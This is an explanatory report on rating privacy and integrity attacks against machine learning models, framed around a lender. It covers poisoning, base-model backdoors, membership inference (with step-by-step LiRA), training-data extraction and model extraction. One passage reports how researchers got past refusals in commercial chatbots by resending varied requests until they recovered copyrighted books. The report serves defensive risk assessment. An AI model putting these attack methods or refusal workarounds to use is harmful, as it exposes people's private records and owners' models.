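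Papers on poisoning also often assume that the attacker can alter much of the training data. The attacks altered between 10 and 30 per cent of it in 20 of 32 papers on backdoors and in 13 of 16 papers on other poisoning. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources, and found that 10 to 30 per cent was the least common range. Most respondents took either more than that or very little. A success rate measured by altering a fifth of the dataset is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with access to one record in a thousand.

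Nobody appears to have repeated the survey at the same scale. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) had 12 participants, too few to update the survey's percentages. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which drew on 15 people from industry, one participant described opening models to other companies' software, which created several new entry points each time. AI agents have added another route. A company filing from April 2026, reproduced in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), lists agents alongside employees, contractors and vendors that an outsider might trick into giving access to data or systems. These sources suggest that access has widened since 2023, but they can't show by how much.

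### The second way in for poisoning

An attacker who can't edit the lender's training set directly may be able to edit a website that the lender copies into it, so the 6.6 per cent figure may understate how often poisoning is possible.

The survey allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Among respondents who said their training data were inaccessible, about 42 per cent took at least 1 per cent of the data from public sources, and 10 per cent took more than three-quarters. Inaccessible datasets made up 71.6 per cent of the sample, so this route adds about 30 per cent of all systems to the 6.6 per cent. That brings the share of systems that an outsider might poison to about 37 per cent, the same as for membership inference.

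That total is probably too high. Some public sources, such as official statistics, are hard for a stranger to alter, and nobody knows how well companies check what they download. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) objects that most poisoning research assumes the attacker can insert or change data, although developers usually keep their data away from ordinary users. It calls for more evidence of how an attacker would do this. The criticism of the research is fair, but it applies less to a company that scrapes pages anyone can edit. The lender can find out how exposed its own model is by listing its data sources and asking who can add to or change each one.

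Third-party models give attackers another route. Of the respondents, 48.1 per cent fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, meaning that they trained it further on their own data. Only 24.3 per cent said that they used no third-party models. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a popular base model needs no access to the lender's systems, but the backdoor has to survive the fine-tuning. Participants at a meeting on software supply chains, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), warned that public models can be vulnerable even after millions of downloads, and that users can't inspect the data used to train them.

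The EU's AI Act, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), distinguishes "data poisoning", which manipulates the training set, from "model poisoning", which manipulates pre-trained components. A risk register that lists only data poisoning may miss attacks on the base model. Some companies already make their suppliers responsible for these checks. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker, requires its suppliers to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources to protect against poisoning and backdoors.

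A downloaded model can carry ordinary malware as well as a backdoor. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces models with security warnings into the fine-tuned versions and applications that people build from them. One kind of warning concerns malicious code that runs when somebody loads the file. The lender should handle this under its general software rules, not count it as poisoning.

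### When one attack opens the way to another

The access table treats the attacks separately, but an attacker can use one to make another easier. In *Truth Serum*, for example, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) poisoned a model to find out who was in its training data.

A very simple classifier shows how this works. Suppose that a model labels a loan application by finding the three most similar records in its training data and taking a majority vote. The attacker wants to know whether a neighbour's record, labelled "repaid", is among them. Before training, the attacker plants three records:

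1. an exact copy of the neighbour's record, labelled "repaid";
2. another exact copy, labelled "defaulted";
3. a very slightly altered copy, also labelled "defaulted".

Later, the attacker asks the model about the neighbour. If the real record is in the data, the three nearest records are the real one and the two exact copies, and "repaid" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered copy takes the third place and "defaulted" wins. The attacker learns with certainty whether the neighbour's record is in the data, because the copies make that record the deciding vote.

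Neural networks don't count votes, so Tramèr and colleagues used a rougher version of the attack. They planted several copies of a target image, all with the same wrong label. The network learned the wrong label, so the correctly labelled original, if present, was an outlier with a large effect on the result. For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the right answer was at least 99.98 per cent whether or not the picture was in the training data. After 16 poisoned copies, confidence was between 0.4 and 28.5 per cent if the picture was in the data and never above 2.4 per cent if it wasn't, so any score above 2.4 per cent showed that the picture was in the data.

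Researchers usually judge a membership inference attack by the share of members it identifies (the true-positive rate) when it mislabels very few non-members as members. When it mislabelled one non-member in a thousand, the attack identified 7 per cent of members without poisoning and 59 per cent with eight poisoned copies for each target. The training set had about 25,000 images, so the eight copies for one target made up about 0.03 per cent of it, far below the fractions in most poisoning papers.

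Poisoning also reduced the computation the attack needed. The strongest earlier attacks require the attacker to train many similar models, 128 in this experiment, to learn how confident a model normally is about each record. With 16 poisoned copies, the attacker could skip this step, apply one threshold to every image and still find 43 per cent of members. Without poisoning, a single threshold did no better than chance. Poisoning made extraction easier too. The researchers hid a six-digit number in a language model's training text, and planting 64 sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to recover it from 9,018 to 230.

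To carry out this attack, the attacker must have the target's record, or something close to it, before training starts, and must be able to add training data and query the finished model. Training with differential privacy would protect against the attack.

For the ranking, the team can treat the extra access as a probability. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker can plant records, the expected true-positive rate is

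0.10 × 59% + 0.90 × 7% = 12.2%

When poisoning raises the success rate of membership inference, the harm is still to privacy. If the team also adds the leak to the harm from poisoning, it counts the same loss twice.

Model extraction can also be a first step toward attacks that need the weights, such as evasion, as Liu and colleagues point out. A stolen copy may not help as much with privacy attacks. The thief trained it on their own inputs and the original model's answers, so the lender's records affected it only indirectly.

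Liu and colleagues also found that models that are easy to copy tend to leak less about membership. They trained 20 classifiers, using five network designs on each of four image datasets. Across these models, the correlation between success at membership inference and at model extraction was −0.82. They attribute this to overfitting, the tendency to fit training examples better than new ones. Overfitting makes membership inference work, but they say it hinders copying because the attacker doesn't have the examples that the model memorised. With one of the designs, the copy agreed with the original on 93 per cent of clothing pictures but on only 52 per cent of photographs of animals and vehicles, where overfitting was much worse.

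The correlation is weaker evidence than it would usually be with 20 models, because most of the variation in overfitting came from differences between four datasets. The researchers also found the same pattern within two of the datasets, where longer training, up to about 100 passes through the data, helped membership inference and hindered copying. All the models were image classifiers, so the result may not apply to models trained on loan records or to language models.

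Still, a team should not enter the highest published success rate for each attack for the same model, because the two rates may come from models with opposite weaknesses. A defence can also weaken one attack while strengthening the other. When Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on celebrity faces with differential privacy, membership inference became no more accurate than guessing, but agreement between the extracted copy and the original rose from 80 to 90 per cent. On the photographs of animals and vehicles, the same defence reduced agreement from 66 to 50 per cent.

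### Insiders, partners and published weights

An employee who runs the training process has little use for membership inference, since they can check the training data directly. Their easiest attack on the model itself is poisoning. Stealing the training records or the weights is ordinary theft and belongs with the company's other insider risks. Training-data extraction can still be useful to a contractor who writes the training code but isn't allowed to see the data. Tramèr and colleagues note that earlier researchers have shown that such a person can use the trained model to smuggle the records out.

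A partner may have more access than a customer but less than an employee. Tramèr and colleagues tested a partner that supplies half of the training data, as when two hospitals train a model together without showing each other their patients' records. The dishonest partner gave all its own examples the same label. Membership inference then found 16 per cent of the other side's records, up from 9 per cent without the poisoning, again with one false positive per thousand non-members. The gain is much smaller than in the targeted attack, but the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim in advance. Cryptography that hides each side's data from the other doesn't prevent this attack, because the partner follows the agreed procedure but supplies bad data.

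Outside safety testers also count as partners. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that testers who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters learn about its weaknesses, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. The testers could also misuse their access.

Publishing the weights gives everybody the fourth level of access. Privacy attacks get easier because attackers can run the model on their own hardware, with no query limit and no log for the owner to check. If the training data are also public, membership inference becomes pointless. The owner can't undo the release, because people keep their copies. An attacker can also add a backdoor to a copy and post it for others to download, which puts those users at risk even though the original model is untouched. Building a model into a phone app comes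 close to publishing it, because users may be able to reverse-engineer the app.

A team considering a release should therefore rank the attacks separately for the model as it stands and for the model after release. Averaging the two rankings would produce one that fits neither situation.

### Access as a gate or a weight

FRAME gives an attack zero risk if the system makes it impossible, so access works as a gate. Bitton and colleagues make access one attribute in a weighted average, so poor access only lowers the score. An average can put an impossible attack above a possible one. Suppose that access has a weight of 0.5, damage 0.3 and success rate 0.2, and that each attribute runs from 0 to 1:

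- Poisoning, with no way in: 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50
- Membership inference, with some access: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.42

The lender would spend its money on an attack that nobody can carry out.

A gate avoids this, but only for the attacker that the team has described. The lender's customers can't poison a model that never trains on anything they submit, so the gate gives poisoning a zero, yet a data supplier could still do it. The solution is to apply the gate to each attacker separately and then add up the results:

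expected loss = harm × sum over attackers of [P(attempt) × P(success with that attacker's access)]

The invented figures from the expected-loss example split up like this:

| Attacker | Membership inference | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.100 | 0 |
| Data supplier | 0 | 0.015 × 0.40 = 0.006 |
| Employee who runs training | 0 | 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.004 |
| Total | 0.100 | 0.010 |
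| Harm | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected loss | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Poisoning ranks first when the supplier and the employee are included as possible attackers, but a team that considered only customers would have ranked it last, with an expected loss of zero.

Assigning zero to an attack route is safe only if somebody has checked that the route is closed. Suppose the lender isn't sure whether an old data feed still carries customers' documents into the training set, and puts the chance at 10 per cent. If customers attempt poisoning in 2 per cent of years, and half of those attempts would succeed with the feed open, this route adds 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 × $2,000,000 = $2,000 to the expected loss. Checking whether the feed is still running would probably cost less than that.

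## Rating membership inference and training-data extraction

In the lender's invented figures, a customer who attempts membership inference succeeds one time in four. To replace that number with a real one, the team has to decide what counts as success. An attack that guesses right 60 per cent of the time may not identify anyone in the training data with confidence, while one that is right 51 per cent of the time may identify a few people almost for certain.

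### How a strong membership attack works

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that the model trained on any record with a low error. It often fails because some records are easy to predict. A routine loan application from a salaried borrower gets a low error whether or not the model trained on it, and an unusual application may get a high error even if the model did. The attacker needs to know what the model's error on a particular record would be with and without training on it.

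Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced an attack that estimates this. They called it LiRA, short for likelihood ratio attack, and researchers still measure newer attacks against it. The attacker takes five steps:

1. Gather data that resemble the training set, and train many reference models (also called shadow models) on random parts of them. Half of the models train on the target record and half don't.
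2. Ask each reference model about the record, and note its confidence p in the right answer.
3. Convert each confidence to log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which makes each group of results roughly follow a bell curve. Work out the average and spread of both groups.
4. Ask the real model about the record, and convert its confidence in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "trained on it" curve at that value by the height of the "not trained on it" curve. If this likelihood ratio is above a chosen threshold, declare the record a member.

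Suppose the reference models that trained on a neighbour's record average 4 on the converted scale, the others average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The lender's model is 98.9 per cent confident, which converts to 4.5. The likelihood ratio is

exp(−(4.5 − 4)² ÷ 2) ÷ exp(−(4.5 − 2)² ÷ 2) = e³ ≈ 20

The model's answer is 20 times as likely if it trained on the neighbour's record. For an easy record, both groups would average about 4, and the attacker would learn almost nothing from the same answer.

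The attack takes little computing when the models are small. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models in most of their experiments, and a small image classifier took six minutes to train, so one machine could train them all in about 26 hours. The same reference models can be used for many target records. A version that uses only models not trained on the target record takes less computing, and it lowered the true-positive rate by at most a fifth. Getting the data is harder. A customer of the lender is unlikely to have thousands of similar loan records, but a rival lender would.

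### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 small pictures and tested the simple low-error attack on those and 25,000 others. The attack classified about 60 per cent of the pictures correctly. Of the 1 per cent with the lowest error, which should have been the most likely to be members, only about 48 per cent were members. The attack was much better at identifying non-members, as the 1 per cent of pictures with the highest error were all non-members.

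An attacker who wants to expose somebody needs the accusations to be right, and average accuracy gives equal credit for correctly clearing people. The better figure to rate is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, here one wrong accusation per thousand non-members. The two measures can disagree badly:

| Attack and data | Average accuracy | True-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
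|---|---|---|
| Low-error attack, pictures in 10 classes | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Older attack that targets only unusual records, same pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, same pictures | 63.8% | 8.4% |
| LiRA, pictures in 100 classes | 82.6% | 27.6% |
| LiRA, small language model trained on Wikipedia text | 65.6% | 1.4% |

Ranking by average accuracy would put the low-error attack well ahead of the one that targets unusual records, although only the second can reliably identify anyone. It would also make the language model appear slightly leakier than the first image classifier, even though LiRA confidently identified six times as many members of the classifier's training set as of the language model's.

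### From success rate to confidence

Even the better figure doesn't show how sure the attacker can be about one person. That also depends on the prior, the chance before the attack that the person is in the training data. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, used the standard formula, in which TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates:

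confidence = (prior × TPR) ÷ (prior × TPR + (1 − prior) × FPR)

Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 10 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. With a prior of 1 per cent, the calculation is

(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.00100 ÷ 0.00199 = 0.50

The table shows what happens if the attacker tests a million people:

| Prior | Members correctly accused | Non-members wrongly accused | Confidence in each accusation |
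|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The attack is equally good in all three rows. Most papers test on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row, so their results look more alarming than they would for an attacker searching through a whole population.

A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR ÷ FPR, which is 100 here. To be 90 per cent sure, the attacker needs final odds of 9 to 1, so the starting odds must be at least 0.09 to 1, a prior of about 8 per cent. The attack therefore mainly threatens people the attacker already suspects of being in the training data, such as a neighbour who once mentioned getting a loan from this lender, rather than someone picked from the phone book.

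The team should write down a prior for each attacker it considers, and the level of confidence that counts as success. Microsoft requires "sufficient" confidence, which leaves the level to the analyst, and 90 per cent would be reasonable. The chance of exposing one chosen person is the prior times the true-positive rate. For a neighbour with a prior of 50 per cent and a true-positive rate of 10 per cent, that is 0.50 × 0.10 = 5 per cent, much less than the one in four that the lender started with. An attacker who tests many people gets more chances, so the team should count each test as an attempt.

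A stricter threshold gives the attacker more confidence but finds fewer members. On the pictures in 10 classes, LiRA found 2.2 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. With a prior of 0.01 per cent, that would raise confidence from 1 to 18 per cent. But Jebreel and Sánchez point out that attackers can't set the threshold this precisely, because they can't check it against the real model's training data and have to use a threshold from their reference models. When Jebreel and Sánchez did this with a well-trained classifier, they aimed for one false positive in 100,000 but got 33 on average, and the number varied widely from model to model. Average confidence was 91 per cent with a prior of 10 per cent and 67 per cent with a prior of 1 per cent.

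The owner's training methods make a large difference too. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA on the same 10 classes of pictures after training the classifier in three ways. The confidence column applies the formula to their results:

| How the owner trained the model | Accuracy on new pictures | TPR at a 0.1% FPR | Confidence with a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA experiments | 93.6% | 10.3% | 51% |
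| With stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 22% |
| With those measures, starting from a larger pre-trained model | 97.0% | 0.5% | 5% |

Here the more private models were also more accurate. On shopping records, which are closer to the lender's data, measures against overfitting cut the attack's true-positive rate from 4.5 to 0.8 per cent but lowered the model's accuracy by 1.7 points. Carlini and colleagues consider that dataset too simple to reveal much about realistic privacy risks, so the lender shouldn't copy either rate into its own assessment.

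The lender can do a quick check without running an attack by dividing a model's average error on new examples by its average error on training examples. Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA's success closely followed this ratio, which was 71 for the first model in the table, 1.9 for the second and 1.4 for the third. A high ratio is a good reason to run the full attack. But one run won't reliably identify the people to protect, because repeated runs at very strict thresholds flagged different records.

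### Results on language models

LiRA is hard to test on large language models because training even one reference model takes so much compute. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, on web text (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). For each attack, they used 128 reference models and drew training sets at random from a fixed pool, so that half of the pool were members.

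The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a membership inference attack scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. AUC is an average and has the same weaknesses as average accuracy, but most available results on language models use it.

When the models were trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, and the amount of text grew in proportion to model size, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was 0.592 for the smallest model, 0.699 for one with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Bigger models leaked more only when the researchers kept the amount of text fixed.

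Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. The AUC was 0.620 for a model trained in a single pass over its data, and 0.744 for the same design trained in two passes over half as much text. Over ten passes, another model's AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Texts that a model saw late in training were easier to identify, and longer texts often were too.

The most useful result for a rating is the attack's accuracy on its most confident guesses. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Half of the texts tested were in the training data, so being in the top 1,000 multiplied the odds of membership by only about 713 ÷ 287 = 2.5. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 1 per cent would raise it to about 2.4 per cent, an increase too small for most attackers to use.

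These models were small by current standards. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, whose developers publish the training data. It did not test LiRA, which takes more computation than those attacks. Two attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, adjusts the model's error for how easily the text compresses. Among the attacks that worked at all, average AUC rose from 0.61 on the smallest model to 0.68 on the 13-billion-parameter one, and was only 0.01 higher on the 32-billion-parameter one.

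The better attacks had an average AUC of 0.86 on text from purpose-built collections of maths problems, compared with 0.59 on everything else. The number of copies in the training data doesn't explain the gap, because ordinary web pages that appeared nine times each were harder to identify than maths problems that appeared 1.5 times on average. A company that trains a model on a small curated collection therefore can't assume that the low overall average applies to its model.

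Fine-tuning carries much more risk, because developers often make several passes over a small private dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the attacker to train any reference models. The attack examines only the words in a text that the fine-tuned model fails to predict, and checks whether that model still gives them a higher probability than the original public model does. Training adjusts a model most strongly on the words it gets wrong, so those words show the clearest signs of memorisation.

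They compared models whose owners adjust every weight with models fine-tuned by LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. The training data were news articles, and the last column again applies the confidence formula:

| Model | Fine-tuning | TPR at a 0.1% FPR | Confidence with a prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | All weights | 33.1% | 77% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LoRA | 0.1% | 1% |
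| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | All weights | 98.1% | 91% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | LoRA | 4.3% | 30% |

If the lender fine-tunes every weight of a chatbot on customers' emails, anyone who has a copy of an email could tell with near certainty whether it was in the training data. Using LoRA would reduce this risk by an amount that varies. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the attack found 18 per cent of members for the table's Llama 2 model with LoRA, and 47 per cent when the same kind of model had trained on a different set of news stories. Training for fewer passes also helps, but only partly. In a separate test on a larger GPT-2 model, the attack found 90 per cent of members after three passes and 54 per cent after one.

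The attacker needs a copy of the original model and the probability the model gives to each word of a text they supply. A chatbot that returns only its replies doesn't provide those probabilities, so the lender should enter these rates only for an attacker who can get the probabilities.

### When a test measures the wrong thing

Before Hayes and colleagues published their results, several papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 on pre-trained language models. Many of those tests used old articles as members and articles written after the model's training as non-members. An attack could therefore score well by telling old articles from new ones, without detecting what the model had memorised.

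*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) tested membership inference attacks on older and newer Wikipedia articles, none of which the model had trained on. The attacks still separated the older articles from the newer ones. With the difference in dates removed, one attack's AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 depending on which random samples were compared.

Other researchers tested datasets without using the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership attacks on language models, examined six datasets assembled after the models' release. In all six, a classifier that only counted words found strong differences between supposed members and non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that matching two sets on average may not be enough, since unusual texts can still reveal which set they came from.

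Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A word-counting classifier then did no better than chance. When they undid the matching, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42. On web pages about maths, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. So a team can't correct for a badly designed test by marking its result down a little, and should leave the result out.

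*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) gives two possible explanations for the low scores on well-designed tests. A single training pass through an enormous dataset may leave little trace of any one text. Members and non-members may also share so many phrases that the distinction between them becomes less clear. For example, a press release that 50 newspapers reprinted is in some sense in the training data even if one newspaper's version isn't.

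*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can measure an attack's false-positive rate without a proper sample of texts that could have been in the training data but weren't. An outsider attacking a commercial language model rarely has such a sample, so they have no sound way to turn a high score for somebody's blog post into a level of confidence that the model was trained on it.

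### Recovering text from a model

Training-data extraction can work even where membership inference is weak, because the attacker doesn't need a statistical test if the model outputs the training text. Researchers often measure extraction by giving the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a 100-token passage from the training data and checking whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly.

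One try per text understates the risk from a patient attacker. If the model produces the right continuation with probability q on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is one in a thousand, a single try almost always fails, but about 2,300 tries give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success.

Hayes and colleagues used this approach to test whether the texts most exposed to membership inference were also the easiest to extract. Of the thousand texts that LiRA ranked highest, 713 were members, and even the easiest of these to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. An attacker who can identify a member therefore can't necessarily recover its contents, so the team should estimate the two success rates separately.

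Some texts come out far more easily. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues recovered entire copyrighted books, almost word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights, after giving it a short passage to start from. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried four commercial models, which have safeguards meant to stop this. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers sent many variations of the request until one got through. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

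| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The shares count only long passages that matched the book almost exactly. Each is from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table doesn't show which company protects its training data best. Ahmed and colleagues ran the experiments in August and September 2025, and newer models may behave differently. They told the four companies about their findings and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days.

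Harry Potter is close to the worst case for extraction. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Cooper and colleagues had already found to be heavily memorised, yet most of their experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. A famous novel is also copied and quoted all over the web, whereas a customer's complaint probably appears in the lender's data once.

Checking the result is also harder with private data. The researchers had the book to compare with the output, but someone who gets a name and account number out of the lender's chatbot can't easily tell whether the customer is real or invented. Membership tests help, and Ilić and colleagues expect their attack to do this better than earlier ones. Better membership inference could therefore make extraction more harmful, even though Hayes and colleagues found no link between the two for individual texts.

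The lender can measure extraction directly for its own rating. Before training, it adds a few invented records containing random numbers to the data, and afterwards it counts how many tries it takes to extract them from the model. Carlini and colleagues mention this kind of test and note that it takes more work than an ordinary membership attack because the owner has to change the training process. The result is specific to the lender's own model, data and number of training passes, unlike the figures in published studies.

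The harm from extraction depends on which data is extracted. Leaked emails hurt the customers who wrote them, and the legal consequences of leaking personal data add to the lender's losses. Extracting books harms their authors and may also expose the developer to copyright claims. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court, in a ruling now under appeal, found that memorised text could infringe copyright both in a model's output and in the model itself.

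### When membership alone does harm

Knowing that someone is in a dataset reveals whatever everyone in it has in common, such as a diagnosis in a disease registry. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack that reliably identifies even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates privacy, however many others it misses.

Learning that a page was in a general web crawl usually reveals almost nothing, though it could do some harm if the page's owner had published it by mistake and then deleted it. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* suggests that tests on large language models should look at leaks people care about, such as personal details or whether a particular user's writing is in the training data.

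The harm of membership inference against the lender's model depends on whose records are in the training set. An attacker who confirms that somebody is in it learns that they defaulted if the set contains only defaulters, but only that they applied if it contains every applicant. The team should identify what is true of everybody in the dataset and of few people outside it, then rate the harm of revealing that.

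Membership inference can rate high on harm but low on likelihood, or the reverse. A registry of 5,000 patients in a country of 50 million gives a random citizen a prior of 0.01 per cent, so a positive result from the worked attack would leave the attacker only 1 per cent sure that the citizen is in the registry. If the attacker knows that a colleague visits the clinic where one patient in five has the disease, the prior is 20 per cent and a positive result makes the attacker 96 per cent sure.

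False accusations also do damage. With a prior of 1 per cent, the attack in the worked example accuses almost as many outsiders as members, and an employer who acted on the results would turn away healthy people along with sick ones. Jebreel and Sánchez say that low confidence gives real members some plausible deniability, but they don't claim that it removes the risk. The attacker still has a short list of people to investigate. A team that enters zero harm whenever confidence is below 90 per cent will miss both the harm to outsiders and the remaining risk to members.

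### Whether the owner would notice

Membership inference gives the target model's operator very little to notice. In LiRA, the attacker trains the reference models on their own computers and sends the target one ordinary query for each record in a table, much as a loan applicant would query a lender's model to check an offer. For each picture, Jebreel and Sánchez sent 18 queries, using slightly shifted and mirrored copies. The attack by Ilić and colleagues also sends the target a single query.

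Extraction is usually easier to detect. Thousands of failed requests from one account should stand out, as should a customer who keeps asking a support chatbot to continue a document. An owner can also compare the chatbot's replies with its training data and block close matches. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request for the book, so there were no repeated refusals to detect. An attacker can also spread requests across accounts.

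Neither attack changes the model, so it keeps working normally and customers have no reason to complain. The owner may not detect extraction until somebody publishes the leaked text, and may never detect membership inference. If the weights are public, the owner has no log to check. Studies seldom measure how often owners notice these attacks, so for now the lender has to estimate the detection delay from the traffic each attack would create, and it should assume that it won't notice membership inference.

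### What differential privacy caps

Measures against overfitting lower the success of known attacks without guaranteeing anything about new ones. Differential privacy does give a guarantee. The usual training method limits how far any one record can move the weights at each step, then adds random noise. Two numbers describe the result: ε (epsilon), which is smaller when the protection is stronger, and δ (delta), a very small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. For any membership attack,

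TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true-positive rate can't exceed 2.718 × 0.1 = 0.27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the worked attack. The attacker's confidence after a positive result can't exceed about 2.7 per cent with a prior of 1 per cent, or 73 per cent with a prior of 50 per cent. These limits apply however much computing power the attacker has, and even if they have planted records in the training data, as in *Truth Serum*.

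The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The worked attack multiplies the odds of membership by 100, or about e^4.6, so only a guarantee with ε below about 4.6 rules it out. At ε = 8, the formula's upper bound on the true-positive rate is above 100 per cent, so it sets no limit. An attack on such a model may still perform poorly, but the lender would have to show that by testing.

The cap normally applies to one record, and a person may have several. If a customer has five loan records and ε is 1 for each, the customer's guarantee is only as strong as ε = 5. The cap at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate then rises from 0.27 per cent to about 15 per cent. The lender should ask whoever trains the model whether the stated ε applies to a record or to a person.

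Differential privacy limits extraction in a similar way. Suppose one customer's record contains a random six-digit number, which a stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing in one try. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, seeing the model can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. If δ is one in 100,000, the limit is about 13 in a million, most of it due to δ. A secret that appears in many customers' records gets much less protection, because the guarantee covers the influence of one record at a time.

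Jebreel and Sánchez treat ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection, and say that few companies use differential privacy because it makes models less accurate and training slower. A lender that does use it can enter the cap it provides as the highest possible success rate. Other lenders have only the success rate of the best attack they have tried, and a better attack can make that figure out of date even if the model hasn't changed. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the attack by Ilić and colleagues raised the true-positive rate from 1.8 to 14 per cent at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (September 2026) reported an improvement of more than 25 per cent over strong existing attacks at low false-positive rates.

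## Rating model extraction

The owner of a copied model still has the original, so the loss from model extraction is hard to see and to price. The work involved also varies, from the 21 queries needed to copy some loan models exactly to the many millions of queries allegedly sent by companies accused of copying Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

### Three goals

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, distinguish two aims. An attacker seeking accuracy wants a copy that does a task as well as the original, while one seeking fidelity wants a copy that gives the same output on every input, including those the original gets wrong. An attacker may also aim to recover some or all of the model's parameters.

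A copy can match the original model's accuracy without matching its individual predictions, which is what fidelity measures. Suppose the lender's model and a copy each predict repayment correctly for 90 per cent of applicants. If they make their mistakes on different applicants, they disagree about 20 per cent of all applicants. A rival lender could still use that copy to make loans, but it would be much less reliable for a fraudster who wanted to test a false application before submitting it.

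| Goal | What the copy is good for | Cost in queries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Competing with the owner, or avoiding its fees | From under 100 to over 100,000 in published attacks; millions in the Claude campaigns |
| Fidelity | Predicting how the original will treat a chosen input | Usually more than accuracy, since the copy must also match the mistakes |
| Parameters | An exact copy of a simple model, or a design secret of a large one | 21 for a simple loan model; about a million to find the width of one language model |

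The figures for published attacks come from the 40 papers that Grosse and colleagues counted.

Attackers can copy simple models exactly, unlike most others. Many lenders use logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total into a probability p of repayment. An attacker can recover the total by calculating log(p ÷ (1 − p)). A model that uses 20 facts has 20 weights and a constant, so the attacker can work out the whole model by submitting 21 sufficiently different applications and solving the resulting 21 equations.

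If the lender returns only "approve" or "decline", the attacker can still find the dividing line. They take one application that the model approves and one that it declines, try the midpoint, and keep halving the gap. Ten halvings locate a point on the line to within about a thousandth of the original gap, and 20 such points are enough to determine the line. That takes about 200 queries and gives the attacker the decision rule, though not the probabilities. A lender shouldn't rely on query limits to protect a model this simple.

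### Recovering part of a language model

Nobody can solve for the parameters of a large neural network this way. Earlier researchers recovered the parameters of small networks almost exactly, but Carlini and colleagues list several reasons those methods don't scale to commercial language models, including the models' size, more complicated components and limited output precision. Their 2024 attack targeted only the last layer.

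A language model first turns the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer is a matrix, W, which converts the hidden state into a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

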